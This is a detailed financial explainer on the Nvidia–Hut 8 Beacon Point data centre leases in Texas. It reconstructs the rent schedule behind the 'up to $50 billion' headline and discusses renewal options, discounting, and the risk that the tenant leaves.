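# How the Nvidia–Hut 8 Beacon Point leases add up to as much as $50 billion

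## The campus, the two leases and the figures in the headlines

Beacon Point is a data centre campus under construction in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. Hut 8, a Miami company that began in bitcoin mining, is developing it. In 2026 Hut 8 let the whole campus to a single tenant under two 15-year leases. Hut 8 did not name the tenant in its announcements, but the Financial Times reported on 28 July that it is Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. News reports put the value of the deal at up to $50 billion.

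Of that sum, $19.6 billion, or about 39%, is rent that the tenant has committed to pay over the first 15 years of each lease. The other $30.6 billion is rent for a further 15 years, which the tenant may take up five years at a time or not at all. Hut 8 would receive the full $50 billion as rent over about 30 years, and it has to finish the buildings first. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA’s Reported $50B Lease and the Nuclear-Powered AI Factory* points out that the sum is not an equity investment or an upfront payment.

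### From bitcoin miner to AI landlord

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers around the clock to earn newly issued bitcoin, and electricity is their largest running cost. Mining companies learned to find land with big grid connections, and developers of AI data centres are short of such sites. Hut 8 changed customers quickly. In November 2025, Hut 8 (2025) still described its infrastructure as serving uses "such as Bitcoin mining and high-performance computing", and it held 13,696 bitcoin, worth $1.6 billion at the end of September. By July 2026, Hut 8 (2026) listed AI first and referred to mining only as "ASIC compute", named after the single-purpose chips that miners use.

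Beacon Point went through the same change. When Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease, it said it had originally planned the site for American Bitcoin Corp., an affiliated mining company, and had backed it because it expected to get power there quickly. The site is probably the undisclosed 1-gigawatt Texas one in Blockspace's *Hut 8 Q3 earnings*, which covers four of Hut 8's developments in 2025. Hut 8 then turned the site over to AI as demand for power accelerated. Its chief executive, Asher Genoot, calls the strategy "power-first", a phrase that also heads MarketBeat's *Hut 8 Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. It means securing the electricity first and then choosing whichever use of the site pays best.

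Hut 8 had signed only one AI lease before Beacon Point, in December 2025 at River Bend, its Louisiana campus. That lease covers 245 megawatts (MW) for 15 years at $7 billion. Google backstopped the base term, promising to pay if the tenant does not, according to EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026). Hut 8 was still building River Bend when it signed the first Beacon Point lease, so its record as an AI landlord was short, and it lists its limited operating history among the risks to its forecasts.

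The move away from mining has continued. On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models. The lease covers about 200 MW of power that is already connected. An automated summary of the company's regulatory filing that day, secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), also lists an amended hosting agreement with American Bitcoin and a notice to remove about 200 MW. The AI developer is probably taking American Bitcoin's place, although the summary lists the two items separately.

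### What the landlord supplies and what the tenant brings

Hut 8 supplies the land, the grid connection, the building and the cooling, and the tenant brings the chips and servers. Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) described the first lease as a deal "to provide computing power", which is imprecise because Hut 8 doesn't supply the computers. The tenant's spending on them is separate from the rent and isn't included in either the $19.6 billion or the $50.2 billion.

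The site covers 525 acres, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*. AEP Texas, the local electricity delivery company, is to connect it to the grid. Hut 8 has promised to cool the campus without municipal water, using a closed loop that recirculates the same liquid. The promise matters locally because the area was in a Stage 3 drought when a Corpus Christi television station covered the plans in *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026).

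Nvidia also has a publicly disclosed role in the landlord's work. Hut 8 names it as technology partner and is building the campus to Nvidia's DSX reference architecture, a template for very large AI data centres. Such a template sets much of how a hall must deliver power and remove heat, because the building has to suit chips that the tenant will install a year or more after the design is settled.

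### Two leases, eleven weeks apart

Hut 8 announced the first lease on 6 May 2026. It covered 352 MW and was worth $9.8 billion, or about $25.1 billion if the tenant used every option to extend. In June Hut 8 borrowed $4.25 billion against that lease through a project bond. On 20 July it announced that the same tenant had taken another 352 MW on "substantially the same terms", which doubled the totals to $19.6 billion and $50.2 billion. The Financial Times identified Nvidia as the tenant eight days later, citing five people familiar with the deal.

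Most people first heard of the deal at that last step, and many thought both leases dated from July. Reuters' *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026) said Hut 8 had given the $19.6 billion figure "last week", which was correct for the total, but half of it had been public since May. Taiwan's TechNews, in *卡位 AI 算力市場！傳輝達豪砸 500 億美元承租德州資料中心* (2026), merged the two leases into a single 15-year lease worth about $19.6 billion. The Next Web got the order of the leases right but wrote that the tenant had been a mystery for "the better part of a fortnight", when nearly twelve weeks had passed since Hut 8 first declined to name it.

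The tenant decided on the second lease separately, after Hut 8 had already raised the debt for the first phase. It came back within eleven weeks for as much capacity again, on nearly the same terms, so it evidently did not regret the first lease. Genoot called the second lease "the strongest validation an asset can receive", but he is the seller, and no hall had yet opened for the tenant to judge. The second lease also left Hut 8 more dependent on one customer, which in July accounted for 704 of the 949 MW of computing capacity that the company had leased out for AI.

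### The terms of the leases

Both leases are triple-net, so the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and running costs on top of the rent. The first 15 years are the base term. In its first-quarter results, Hut 8 called the first lease "take-or-pay", meaning the tenant owes the rent whether or not it uses the space. This is the main reason for treating base-term rent as committed. An escalator raises the base rent by a fixed 3.0% a year.

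Each lease also gives the tenant three options to renew, each for five years. Hut 8 cannot require the tenant to renew. If the base terms run from the expected first deliveries, they end in 2042 and 2043.

Contract value is the sum of all rent due over a stated period. The sum is not discounted for time, so a dollar due in 2042 counts as much as a dollar due in 2027. Hut 8 quotes contract value for both the base term and the full 30 years, and much of the confusion in the coverage comes from giving both figures without saying which is which.

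Net operating income, or NOI, is the rent less any property costs that the landlord cannot pass on to the tenant. Hut 8 expects $9.8 billion of NOI from each lease over the base term, equal to the contract value, so it assumes it will bear almost none of those costs. That is plausible under a triple-net lease, though Hut 8 warns that unforeseen costs could arise. NOI is also well above profit because it leaves out head-office expenses, depreciation and interest, which is a large expense when the owner borrows to build the campus.

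Hut 8 calls the Beacon Point tenant "high-investment-grade", by which it means AA− or better. According to BitcoinMiningStock's *Hut 8 Corp. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, the company's managers described the tenant as "AA-equivalent". Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay, and investment grade covers everything from BBB− (Baa3 on Moody's scale) upwards. Hut 8's own River Bend bonds are rated BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

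| | First lease | Second lease | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | |
| IT capacity | 352 MW | 352 MW | 704 MW |
| Utility capacity | about 500 MW | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Base term | 15 years | 15 years | |
| Base-term contract value | $9.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Escalator | 3.0% a year | 3.0% a year | |
| Average annual NOI, once fully running | $655 million | $655 million | $1.31 billion |
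| Renewal options | three of 5 years | three of 5 years | |
| Contract value with every option used | about $25.1 billion | about $25.1 billion | $50.2 billion |
| First data hall expected | third quarter of 2027 | second quarter of 2028 | |

Hut 8 published the value with options for the first lease and for the campus, and the figure for the second lease is the difference between them. The dates in the bottom row are when Hut 8 expects to hand over the first hall of each phase.

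Some larger reported totals cover Hut 8's whole AI business. The $26.6 billion in the July announcement is Beacon Point's $19.6 billion plus River Bend's $7 billion. In December the company raised that total to $35.4 billion, or about $89.1 billion with all options. EconoTimes noticed a discrepancy, because $26.6 billion plus the new $7.2 billion lease is only $33.8 billion. The unexplained $1.6 billion is a reason to use the individual leases, which are simple to add up, rather than the company-wide totals.

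### Why a one-gigawatt campus has 704 megawatts to let

The gigawatt is utility capacity, the most power the grid connection can deliver. Hut 8 has an agreement with AEP Texas for 1,000 MW and expects to receive the first of it in the first quarter of 2027. The 704 MW is IT capacity, the power available to the computers. The remaining 296 MW is for cooling, losses in transformers and other equipment, and everything else on the site that uses electricity.

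Hut 8 allots 500 MW of utility capacity to each 352 MW lease, or about 1.42 MW at the grid connection for every megawatt for the computers. The ratio at River Bend is slightly lower, at about 1.35 (330 MW for 245 MW). The connection must be large enough for the hottest hour of a Texas summer, so on an ordinary day cooling should take a smaller share of the power than these ratios imply.

The grid connection sets the 1,000 MW figure, but the 704 MW of IT capacity depends on engineering. Hut 8 originally designed the first data hall for 224 MW of computers, based on the chips then on the market. Nvidia's newer designs use far more power in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, and Hut 8 redesigned the hall for 352 MW. Before the lease was signed, the redesign had added 57% to the IT capacity Hut 8 could let, using the same land and the same utility allotment.

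The tenant is renting 704 MW, so dividing the rent by the more widely quoted 1,000 MW gives a price per megawatt about 30% too low. The second lease took the 500 MW that the first had left for a later phase, which means the two leases use the whole connection. Hut 8 has no third building to lease at Beacon Point unless it obtains more power or fits more computers into what it has, so under the present leases the total can rise from $19.6 billion to $50.2 billion only if this tenant stays for 30 years.

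### What to settle before trusting the headline

The announcements leave five questions open:

1. How does the sum work? Using every option doubles the length of a lease, yet its value rises from $9.8 billion to $25.1 billion, more than two and a half times.
2. What are the renewal years worth today, when the tenant need not decide on them until the 2040s and the money would arrive later still?
3. Who owes the rent? That means asking how good the evidence for Nvidia is, which company stands behind the leases, and whether the tenant has any way out during the base term.
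4. How did Hut 8 turn the first lease into $4.25 billion of debt, and who loses if the project falls short?
5. What does Hut 8 still have to build and pay for before the rent starts, above all for the second phase?

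## Rebuilding the sum from first-year rent to $50.2 billion

Hut 8's announcements give the 15-year total, the 15-year average and the yearly increase in rent, but not the rent for any single year. Together, those figures are enough to calculate each year's rent.

### The first year's rent

If the first year's rent is R, with a 3.0% escalator the tenant pays 1.03R in year 2, 1.03²R in year 3, and so on up to 1.03¹⁴R in year 15. T is the sum of those 15 payments.

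Now multiply every payment by 1.03. Each becomes the payment for the following year, so 1.03T is the same list with R missing from the front and 1.03¹⁵R added at the end. Subtract T from it and everything the two lists share cancels out:

0.03 × T = 1.03¹⁵R − R

T = R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) / 0.03

Since 1.03¹⁵ is about 1.558, the fifteen-year total T is about 18.6 times the first-year rent R. If the rent stayed flat, the total would be 15 times R.

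Hut 8 expects NOI from each lease, which is practically the same as rent here, to average $655 million a year over the base term, or $9.825 billion in total. Dividing that total by 18.6 gives first-year rent of about $528 million, which fourteen annual increases of 3% raise to $799 million in year 15. Using the rounded total of $9.8 billion gives nearly the same first-year rent, $527 million.

Data centre landlords usually quote rent per kilowatt of IT capacity per month. Each Beacon Point lease covers 352,000 kilowatts, so first-year rent of $528 million works out at exactly $125 per kilowatt per month ($528 million ÷ 352,000 ÷ 12). Because this is such a round number, it is probably the rate that Hut 8 and the tenant agreed on. By year 15 it would have risen to $189.

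The figures from before the redesign imply the same rate. In Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Genoot said that enlarging the first data hall from 224 MW to 352 MW had raised the base-term value from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. At $125 per kilowatt per month, 224 MW would bring in $336 million in the first year and $6.25 billion over 15 years, which matches his figure to within rounding. So the price per kilowatt apparently didn't change, and the extra $3.6 billion came from fitting more computers into the same building.

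Genoot said on the same call that Hut 8 could probably have pushed for another $5 or $10 per kilowatt per month on some of its deals but had chosen not to. At Beacon Point, an extra $10 would raise the rent by 8%, adding about $790 million over the base term of each lease and $4.0 billion to the 30-year total for the campus.

### Thirty years of rises

The table is based on the rent continuing to rise by 3% a year through all three renewal options. It starts from $528 million and applies that increase 29 times.

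| Lease years | Yearly rent, one lease | Rent per kW per month | Total, one lease | Total, both leases | Running total, both leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 (base term) | $528m rising to $799m | $125 to $189 | $9.82bn | $19.64bn | $19.64bn |
| 16–20 (first option) | $823m to $926m | $195 to $219 | $4.37bn | $8.73bn | $28.37bn |
| 21–25 (second option) | $954m to $1,073m | $226 to $254 | $5.06bn | $10.13bn | $38.50bn |
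| 26–30 (third option) | $1,106m to $1,244m | $262 to $295 | $5.87bn | $11.74bn | $50.24bn |
| All 30 years | | | $25.12bn | $50.24bn | |

The results round to Hut 8's published figures of $25.1 billion for the first lease and $50.2 billion for the campus. The match depends slightly on the starting figure. An average of exactly $655 million would give a campus total of $50.26 billion, and a base term of exactly $9.8 billion would give $50.14 billion. A first-year rent of $528 million gives a total between those two and reproduces every published figure, which also supports the $125 rate.

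On this schedule, the rent in any option year is 1.558 times the rent 15 years earlier. Rent on each lease therefore totals $9.8 billion for years 1 to 15 and $15.3 billion for years 16 to 30. The option years make up 61% of the $50.2 billion total, and the final five years account for $11.7 billion, or 23%.

Without yearly rent increases, the two halves would be equal, and 30 years of rent on both leases would total $31.7 billion. The increases add the other $18.6 billion, more than a third of the headline figure. Half of the undiscounted 30-year total would still be unpaid at the start of year 19.

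The tenant has committed only to the top row of the table. Hut 8's second-quarter results, *Power-first execution model compounds*, describe the second lease as take-or-pay, as the first-quarter results described the first. The whole $19.6 billion is therefore take-or-pay. Bloomberg Law's headline on the first lease, "at least $9.8 billion", is more informative than "up to $50 billion".

Each lease has its own three renewal options, so reaching $50.2 billion takes six renewals. The running totals assume that the tenant makes the same choice for both buildings. If it kept one for 30 years and left the other after 15, Hut 8 would collect $34.9 billion.

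### How Hut 8 counted the option years

The table assumes that the escalator continues after year 15. If the rent on each lease instead stayed at its year-15 level of $799 million throughout the option years, the two leases would be worth $43.6 billion over 30 years. If the option years repeated the base term, starting again from the original rent, the total would be twice $19.6 billion, or $39.2 billion. Both totals are too far from $50.2 billion for rounding to explain the difference.

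Hut 8's newest lease is a good test because its periods differ. The 18-year lease of 1 December 2026 has the same triple-net structure and 3% escalator, but two ten-year renewal options. EconoTimes puts its expected average NOI at $400 million a year. With both options, the lease's value would rise from $7.2 billion to about $21.3 billion.

The same formula applies, with 18 years in place of 15. Rent over 18 years totals 23.4 times the first year's rent, so the first year's rent is about $307 million. Over 38 years, the total is 69.2 times the first year's rent, or $21.3 billion. If rent stayed at its year-18 level throughout the option years, the total would be $17.4 billion. If rent in each option year equaled the base-term average, the total would be $15.2 billion.

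| | Rent keeps rising 3% a year | Rent frozen at its last base-term level | Base-term average repeated | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point, both leases | $50.2bn | $43.6bn | $39.2bn | $50.2bn |
| Lease of 1 December 2026 | $21.3bn | $17.4bn | $15.2bn | about $21.3bn |
| River Bend | $17.9bn | $15.5bn | $14.0bn | $17.7bn |

River Bend, the Louisiana lease, fits less well. Hut 8 (2025) valued it at $7.0 billion over 15 years and at up to $17.7 billion with every option, and RTTNews reports the same 3% escalator and three five-year options as at Beacon Point. Continuing the escalator through the renewals gives $17.9 billion. Rounding explains most of the gap but not quite all, so perhaps a small part of River Bend's base-term value doesn't carry over into the renewals. The other two methods miss by more than $2 billion.

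Hut 8 therefore almost certainly calculates rent for the option years by continuing the escalator. The matching sum does not prove that the contract fixes the renewal rent, because the published total only determines the average, $1.02 billion per lease for each option year. A flat rent of that amount from year 16 to year 30 would also give $50.2 billion.

Hut 8's two Beacon Point announcements give the number of renewal options, the length of each and the total if the tenant uses them all, but they don't give a renewal rent or a method for setting one. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* describes the extensions as being at "pre-agreed terms" and the renewal pricing as locked. That may be right, but neither announcement supports it.

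Some commercial leases fix the renewal rent in advance. Others set it at the market rate when the tenant renews, sometimes with the last rent paid as a minimum. If Beacon Point's renewals are at market rates, Hut 8 had to assume a future rent to publish a 30-year total, and the obvious assumption would have been that the 3% rises continue. The total would then be the same under either kind of clause. But with a fixed rent, the tenant would already know that year 16 costs about $195 per kilowatt per month, while at market rates nobody could know the figure until the 2040s.

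In the July announcement, Hut 8 lists the "potential value from renewal options" among its forward-looking statements, its term for expectations and estimates. This doesn't establish whether the renewal rent is fixed. The value would be uncertain even at a fixed rent because the tenant might not renew, and the same list includes the expected contract value.

The renewal clause in the lease would show whether the tenant has agreed to the 3% rise after year 15. American listed companies often have to file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as exhibits to an 8-K, which reports a major event, or to a 10-Q, the quarterly report. But they may black out commercially sensitive terms, which could well include the renewal rent. An investor presentation that repeats the $50.2 billion would add no evidence, since it would rest on the same calculation. Without the clause,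 the 3% rise after year 15 is best treated as Hut 8's assumption rather than a promise by the tenant.

US accounting rules are stricter about option years than the headlines are, including them in a lease's term only when the tenant is reasonably certain to renew. That would be hard to argue for a building that has not opened and whose lease first comes up for renewal in the 2040s, so Hut 8's accounts will probably reflect only the base term.

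The December lease also has a higher rent, at about $128 per kilowatt of utility capacity per month in the first year, against $88 at Beacon Point. The comparison uses utility capacity because the December lease's IT capacity is not public. The December site already has its grid connection, and a Hut 8 affiliate plans to finish building there in the second quarter of 2027. A tenant in a hurry may well pay extra for that, so the 45% difference is not a reliable measure of how much rents rose during 2026.

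### What NOI leaves out

On the May call, Rosenblatt Securities analyst Christopher Brendler asked about Hut 8's forecast that NOI would equal the rent. Genoot replied that Hut 8 only has to maintain the building's structural frame and the landscaping, and that more than 99.9% of the rent becomes NOI.

On that forecast, Hut 8's share of the costs would be less than $10 million per lease over 15 years. That is very little for maintaining the structure of a building that will cost billions, and one serious repair could exceed it. But even a $100 million repair would take only about 1% off the lease's base-term NOI.

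The costs that NOI excludes by definition, mainly construction and interest on the debt, are far larger. Genoot put construction at $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, or $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion for 352 MW. Spread evenly over the base term, that is $210 million to $260 million a year, or 40% to 49% of the first year's rent. Accountants may spread it over a longer period because the building should outlast the base term, but only the base-term rent is certain to be available to pay for it. Each percentage point of interest on the $4.25 billion that Hut 8 borrowed against the first lease adds $42.5 million in a full year before repayments begin, or 8% of the first year's rent.

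Forecast NOI can be far from reported profit. In the first quarter of 2026, Hut 8 lost $253.1 million, mainly because the bitcoin it and American Bitcoin held had fallen in value. The division that will collect the AI rents had revenue of $1.3 million. The $655 million a year was still entirely a forecast, and it covers one lease rather than the whole company that shareholders own.

The December lease may involve a further cost of this kind. According to a secwatch.observer summary, the amended hosting agreement with American Bitcoin includes $25 million upfront, $25 million in removal payments and up to about $410.7 million in monthly payments over 36 months. It is unclear from the summary who pays. If Hut 8 is paying the miner to give up its space, as the removal notice suggests, the total could reach $461 million. That is more than the new lease's average annual NOI, and Hut 8's definition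 of NOI would exclude it.

### Averages, stages and company-wide totals

The $655 million average is 24% higher than the first year's rent, and on the schedule above the rent does not pass $655 million until year 9. However, crypto.news described the average as the annual revenue that the first lease would produce "at full operation". Hut 8's own wording makes the figure easy to misread as the opening rent, because it gives the average "upon stabilization", a property term for the point at which a building is finished and earning its normal income. If the rent began at $655 million and rose by 3% a year, it would total $12.2 billion over 15 years, well above the published $9.8 billion.

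In the first full year, Hut 8 could properly report revenue of about $655 million while collecting $528 million in cash, because US accounting rules generally require a landlord to report rent in equal amounts over the term when a lease has fixed yearly rises. The difference reverses later, when cash rent is higher than reported revenue. Judging whether the rent will cover debt payments in the early years requires the cash figure.

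Dividing the headline total by 30 years overstates the first-year rent. It gives $1.67 billion a year for the campus, but the two leases together start at about $1.06 billion.

Even that $1.06 billion is unlikely to match the rent in any calendar year. The schedule treats all 352 MW of a lease as rented from the same day, but Hut 8 will open the halls in stages, and the second phase starts about three quarters after the first. If rent on half the capacity under a lease began six months after rent on the other half, Hut 8 would collect $396 million in the first 12 months instead of $528 million. Whether it would recover the difference depends on when each hall's 15-year term begins under the contract. If the term begins when the hall opens, Hut 8 would collect the missing rent at the end. If one start date applies to the whole building, Hut 8 would collect rent on the late halls for less time.

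The $26.6 billion for Hut 8's whole AI business already includes $19.6 billion from Beacon Point, so adding it to the campus's $50.2 billion would count that $19.6 billion twice.

In December, Hut 8 put its AI leases at about $89.1 billion with every option included. That nearly matches the sum of the individual leases, which is $89.2 billion, with $50.2 billion for Beacon Point, $17.7 billion for River Bend and $21.3 billion for the new lease. The unexplained $1.6 billion is in the base-term total. Hut 8 said that the new lease had raised this total by 26% to $35.4 billion, which implies that it was about $28.2 billion before the new lease, not $26.6 billion, and so already included the extra $1.6 billion.

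The base-term total is higher but the 30-year total is unchanged, as would happen if some rent had moved from option years into a base term. One more committed year on each Beacon Point lease would add about $1.65 billion, which is close to the gap. That may be a coincidence, and Hut 8's totals don't show which lease changed, if any did. Its published figure for Beacon Point's committed rent is still $19.6 billion.

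## What the renewal years are worth

Only the tenant can decide whether to renew, and it will choose in its own interest. Hut 8 should therefore expect less from the option years than the $30.6 billion they add to the headline total.

### Why the option favours the tenant

Suppose the lease fixes the renewal rent by continuing the 3% escalator, so the rent in year 16 is $195 per kilowatt per month. If similar space rents for $255 by then, the tenant renews and saves $60. If similar space rents for $135, the tenant leaves or uses the threat of leaving to bargain the rent down towards $135.

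If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average market rent is $195, but Hut 8 collects $195 in the good case and $135 in the bad one, an average of $165. That is 15% below the renewal rent, before counting any months when the building is empty.

In this example Hut 8 would do better with no options. The lease would end after 15 years, and Hut 8 could then rent the building to the same tenant or another at the market rate. A fixed-rent option is therefore a concession by the landlord. Hut 8 presumably got something for it in 2026, perhaps a better base rent or just the tenant's signature, but any such benefit is already included in the $19.6 billion.

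In *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*, Faisal (2026) takes the "decades of possible renewals" in Hut 8's December lease as a sign of how far ahead the industry is planning. The renewal options are weak evidence of that, because the tenant owes no rent for those decades unless it renews.

If the Beacon Point renewals are at market rent instead, the tenant has a right to stay but not at a below-market rent, and Hut 8 could collect more or less than $50.2 billion over 30 years. There is some reason to think the rent is fixed. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a law firm's briefing on leases that have to support bonds, recommends that extensions keep the same fixed escalator and avoid a reset to market. But that advice is for landlords in general, and lenders who expect full repayment within the base term have little reason to insist on it.

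The fixed 3% annual rise also means that market rents must grow fairly fast for renewal to save the tenant money. If the market rent for comparable space starts at the same $125 and rises by 2% a year, it will reach $168 in year 16, and renewing one building will cost the tenant about $112 million more that year than renting at the market rate. If the market rent rises by 4% a year, it will reach $225, and renewing will save the tenant about $128 million. Comparable space in 2042 would be a 15-year-old building, which would normally rent for less than a new one.

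### Six decisions between 2042 and 2053

If Hut 8 opens the first halls on schedule and the base terms run from those openings, the first lease comes up for renewal in the third quarter of 2042 and the second in the second quarter of 2043. They come up again in 2047 and 2048, then in 2052 and 2053. If the tenant uses every option, the leases end in 2057 and 2058. Large tenants usually have to give notice well before a lease expires, so the tenant may have to decide on the first renewal in 2041 or earlier. Construction delays would push all these dates back.

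Each renewal at Beacon Point would commit the tenant for five years, compared with a decade under the December lease. The shorter options are more useful to the tenant but less reassuring for Hut 8.

The roughly nine-month gap between the leases may help Hut 8 a little. Hut 8 expects the tenant to train and run AI models on the campus, and training often needs many chips working together on one site. If the tenant wanted to keep all 704 MW together, it would have to renew the first building while still committed to the second. But if it needed less space, it could hand back the first building and keep the second for a few months while it decided.

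### The value on the day the rent starts

The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into that payment if invested today at a chosen interest rate. At 6.129%, $94.22 grows to $100 in a year, so $100 due in a year has a present value of $94.22. That rate is the coupon, or fixed interest rate, on the $4.25 billion of notes that Hut 8 sold against the first lease (Hut 8, 2026).

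Let R be the first year's rent, r the interest rate and n the number of years, and assume that the tenant pays at the end of each year. The first payment is then worth R/(1 + r). Each later payment is 3% bigger than the one before but arrives a year later, so its present value is the previous one multiplied by q = 1.03/(1 + r). Adding up the n values gives the growing-annuity formula:

PV = R/(1 + r) × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) = R × (1 − qⁿ)/(r − 0.03)

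For the two leases together, R is $1.056 billion. At 6.129%, q is 0.9705 and q¹⁵ is 0.638, so the base terms are worth 11.56 times the first year's rent, or $12.2 billion. Over 30 years, the leases are worth 18.94 times the first year's rent, or $20.0 billion. At 10%, a return an investor might want on riskier income, the multiples fall to 8.96 and 12.30, and the values fall to $9.5 billion and $13.0 billion.

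| Lease years | First lease | Second lease | Both leases at 6.129% | Both leases at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 (base term) | 2027–2042 | 2028–2043 | $12.2bn | $9.5bn |
| 16–20 (first option) | 2042–2047 | 2043–2048 | $3.0bn | $1.6bn |
| 21–25 (second option) | 2047–2052 | 2048–2053 | $2.6bn | $1.1bn |
| 26–30 (third option) | 2052–2057 | 2053–2058 | $2.2bn | $0.8bn |
| All 30 years | | | $20.0bn | $13.0bn |

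The table shows each lease's value on the day its rent starts. At 6.129%, moving the valuation date back to December 2026 would lower the values by about 6%, while assuming rent is paid monthly would raise them by about 3%.

Discounting shrinks the option years most because they are furthest away. In year 30 the rent on one lease would be $1,244 million, which has a present value of $209 million at a 6.129% discount rate and $71 million at 10%. The option years make up 61% of the $50.2 billion headline total, but 39% of the present value at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one. All of these figures assume that the tenant renews every time.

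### Allowing for the chance that the tenant leaves

The simplest adjustment is to choose a probability of renewal and apply it at each decision. If the chance of renewal is 75% each time, the tenant has a 75% chance of reaching the first option period, a 56% chance of reaching the second and a 42% chance of reaching the third. Multiplying the rent in each period by the chance of reaching it gives an expected value.

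The last column of the table discounts rent from the base terms at 6.129% and rent from the option years at 10%. Investors accepted 6.129% for lending against rent that the tenant has committed to pay, and option rent is riskier. Weighting option rent by the right probability of renewal doesn't remove this risk, because the tenant is most likely to leave when demand for data centres is weak and Hut 8 would find it hardest to replace the income.

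| Chance of renewal at each decision | Chance that a lease runs 30 years | Undiscounted rent | All at 6.129% | All at 10% | Base at 6.129%, options at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $19.6bn | $12.2bn | $9.5bn | $12.2bn |
| 50% | 13% | $28.0bn | $14.6bn | $10.6bn | $13.4bn |
| 75% | 42% | $36.8bn | $16.8bn | $11.6bn | $14.4bn |
| 90% | 73% | $44.3bn | $18.6bn | $12.4bn | $15.1bn |
| 100% | 100% | $50.2bn | $20.0bn | $13.0bn | $15.7bn |

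The probabilities are assumptions, since no one has data to settle them, but they have little effect on the last column. Raising the chance of renewal from 50% to 90% adds $16 billion to the undiscounted rent but less than $2 billion to the present value. About $13 billion to $15 billion seems a fair range for the present value of this tenant's rent, before construction costs and interest, and most of it comes from the base terms.

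The table assigns no value to a building after the tenant leaves. That is correct for valuing this tenant's rent, but it understates the value of the campus, because Hut 8 would still have the building and its grid connection. If the tenant left one building in 2042 and Hut 8 took a year to find a replacement at 70% of the planned rent, Hut 8 would collect 57% of the rent due on that building in the first option period. It would also pay taxes and insurance while the building was empty, and possibly pay for a refit.

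### Why the tenant might stay

The best reason to renew is the grid connection. A tenant that left both buildings would give up a site with 1,000 MW of utility capacity and would need to find as much elsewhere. Connected power is valuable now, which probably helps explain the higher rent in the December lease. Its value in 2042 is harder to predict, because utilities could build many power lines and power stations in fifteen years if they and their regulators choose to.

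Moving is also expensive, because the tenant would have to fit out another building, install or transfer the computers, and probably pay rent on both sites for a while. If market rents rise by 2% a year, renewing one building for the first five years would cost the tenant about $670 million more than renting comparable space, but it should still renew if moving would cost more than that. Because the difference in rent is so large, the tenant might well ask Hut 8 for a lower rent first.

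The cost of moving will depend on the age of the computers. The tenant will probably have replaced its first chips at least once by 2042, and it could time the next replacement for the end of the lease. It would then install the new machines in the new building and run the old ones until the lease expired, so it would have little to transport.

Tenants seem to prefer expanding where they already lease space. *Data Center Campuses* (Gaon, 2026), a research note for bond investors, reports this preference among larger tenants, citing rating agencies and market participants. On one Phoenix campus, the tenant of the first buildings leased another in advance and held an option on the last. The Beacon Point tenant doubled its space within eleven weeks. At River Bend, Hut 8's tenant Fluidstack has a right of first offer on a possible 1,000 MW expansion, so Hut 8 must offer it the space before anyone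 else.

These are all decisions to add space during a shortage, though, which is different from renewing the lease on an old building. A company that expands at a site because it needs power in 2028 may have no use for the original hall in 2042.

### Why the tenant might leave

Gaon also warns that over a long build-out, tenants may prefer to move into a campus's newer buildings. Developers can put new technology into later buildings without altering earlier ones, so the campus stays competitive while its first buildings fall behind. According to the prospectus for the Phoenix bonds, two further data centres on the campus may compete with the buildings that back the bonds.

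Beacon Point has less of this problem on its own campus, because its two buildings should open less than a year apart and leave no power for a newer one. Competition would come from other campuses, including Hut 8's own. In May 2026, Hut 8 was working on sites with 7,545 MW of possible utility capacity. If the tenant moved to one of those, Hut 8 would keep the customer, but the rent would no longer count towards the $50.2 billion.

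An old data centre can still be useful. Gaon lists two adjacent data centre buildings in Richmond, Virginia, among the properties behind bonds sold in 2025, when the buildings were 27 and 23 years old. The first Beacon Point building would be about 25 at the start of its third option period. The comparison is limited because older properties can need heavy spending to remain in service, and a hall full of AI chips needs much more power and cooling than most data centres of the Richmond buildings' generation had to provide when new.

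Demand could also weaken. When the first lease was announced, The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease* warned that rents on later phases at Beacon Point would fall if the largest cloud companies cut their capital spending, then more than $725 billion a year. The second lease was signed on nearly the same terms, so rents had not fallen by July. But the same risk applies to renewals, and spending has far more time to fall over 15 years. A glut of data centres built in the 2020s would hurt Hut 8 by lowering market rents and giving the tenant more buildings to choose from.

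### What the redesign of the first hall shows

The redesign of the first hall, from 224 MW to 352 MW, is good evidence that a site can outlast a particular design. The land and the grid connection became more valuable when the chips changed, because Hut 8 could lease 57% more capacity.

The change from 224 MW to 352 MW also shows how fast a design can age, since the first plan was out of date before Hut 8 had opened the hall. Several more generations of chips will come out before 2042. If they need even denser racks or a different kind of cooling, the 352 MW hall could become outdated too.

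Hut 8 changed the hall while it was still preparing the site for its first AI tenant. Altering a working data centre is a much bigger job, since it means replacing electrical and cooling equipment, possibly with part of the hall shut down. A refit at a third of Hut 8's estimated construction cost, for example, would come to about $1.2 billion per building, more than a quarter of the rent for the first option period. The tenant might pay for it, but if Hut 8 had to pay to keep the tenant, the renewal would be worth much less to Hut 8 than the rent.

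Hut 8 also cannot expect another 57% gain in computing capacity from the same grid connection. If each phase had 500 MW of utility capacity under both plans, as Hut 8's account implies, the original design allowed about 2.2 MW of grid capacity for every megawatt of computers, and the new one allows 1.42 MW. At River Bend's ratio of 1.35, the same 500 MW would support about 371 MW of computers, only 5% more than now. Even if cooling used no power, the connection could not support more than 500 MW of computers.

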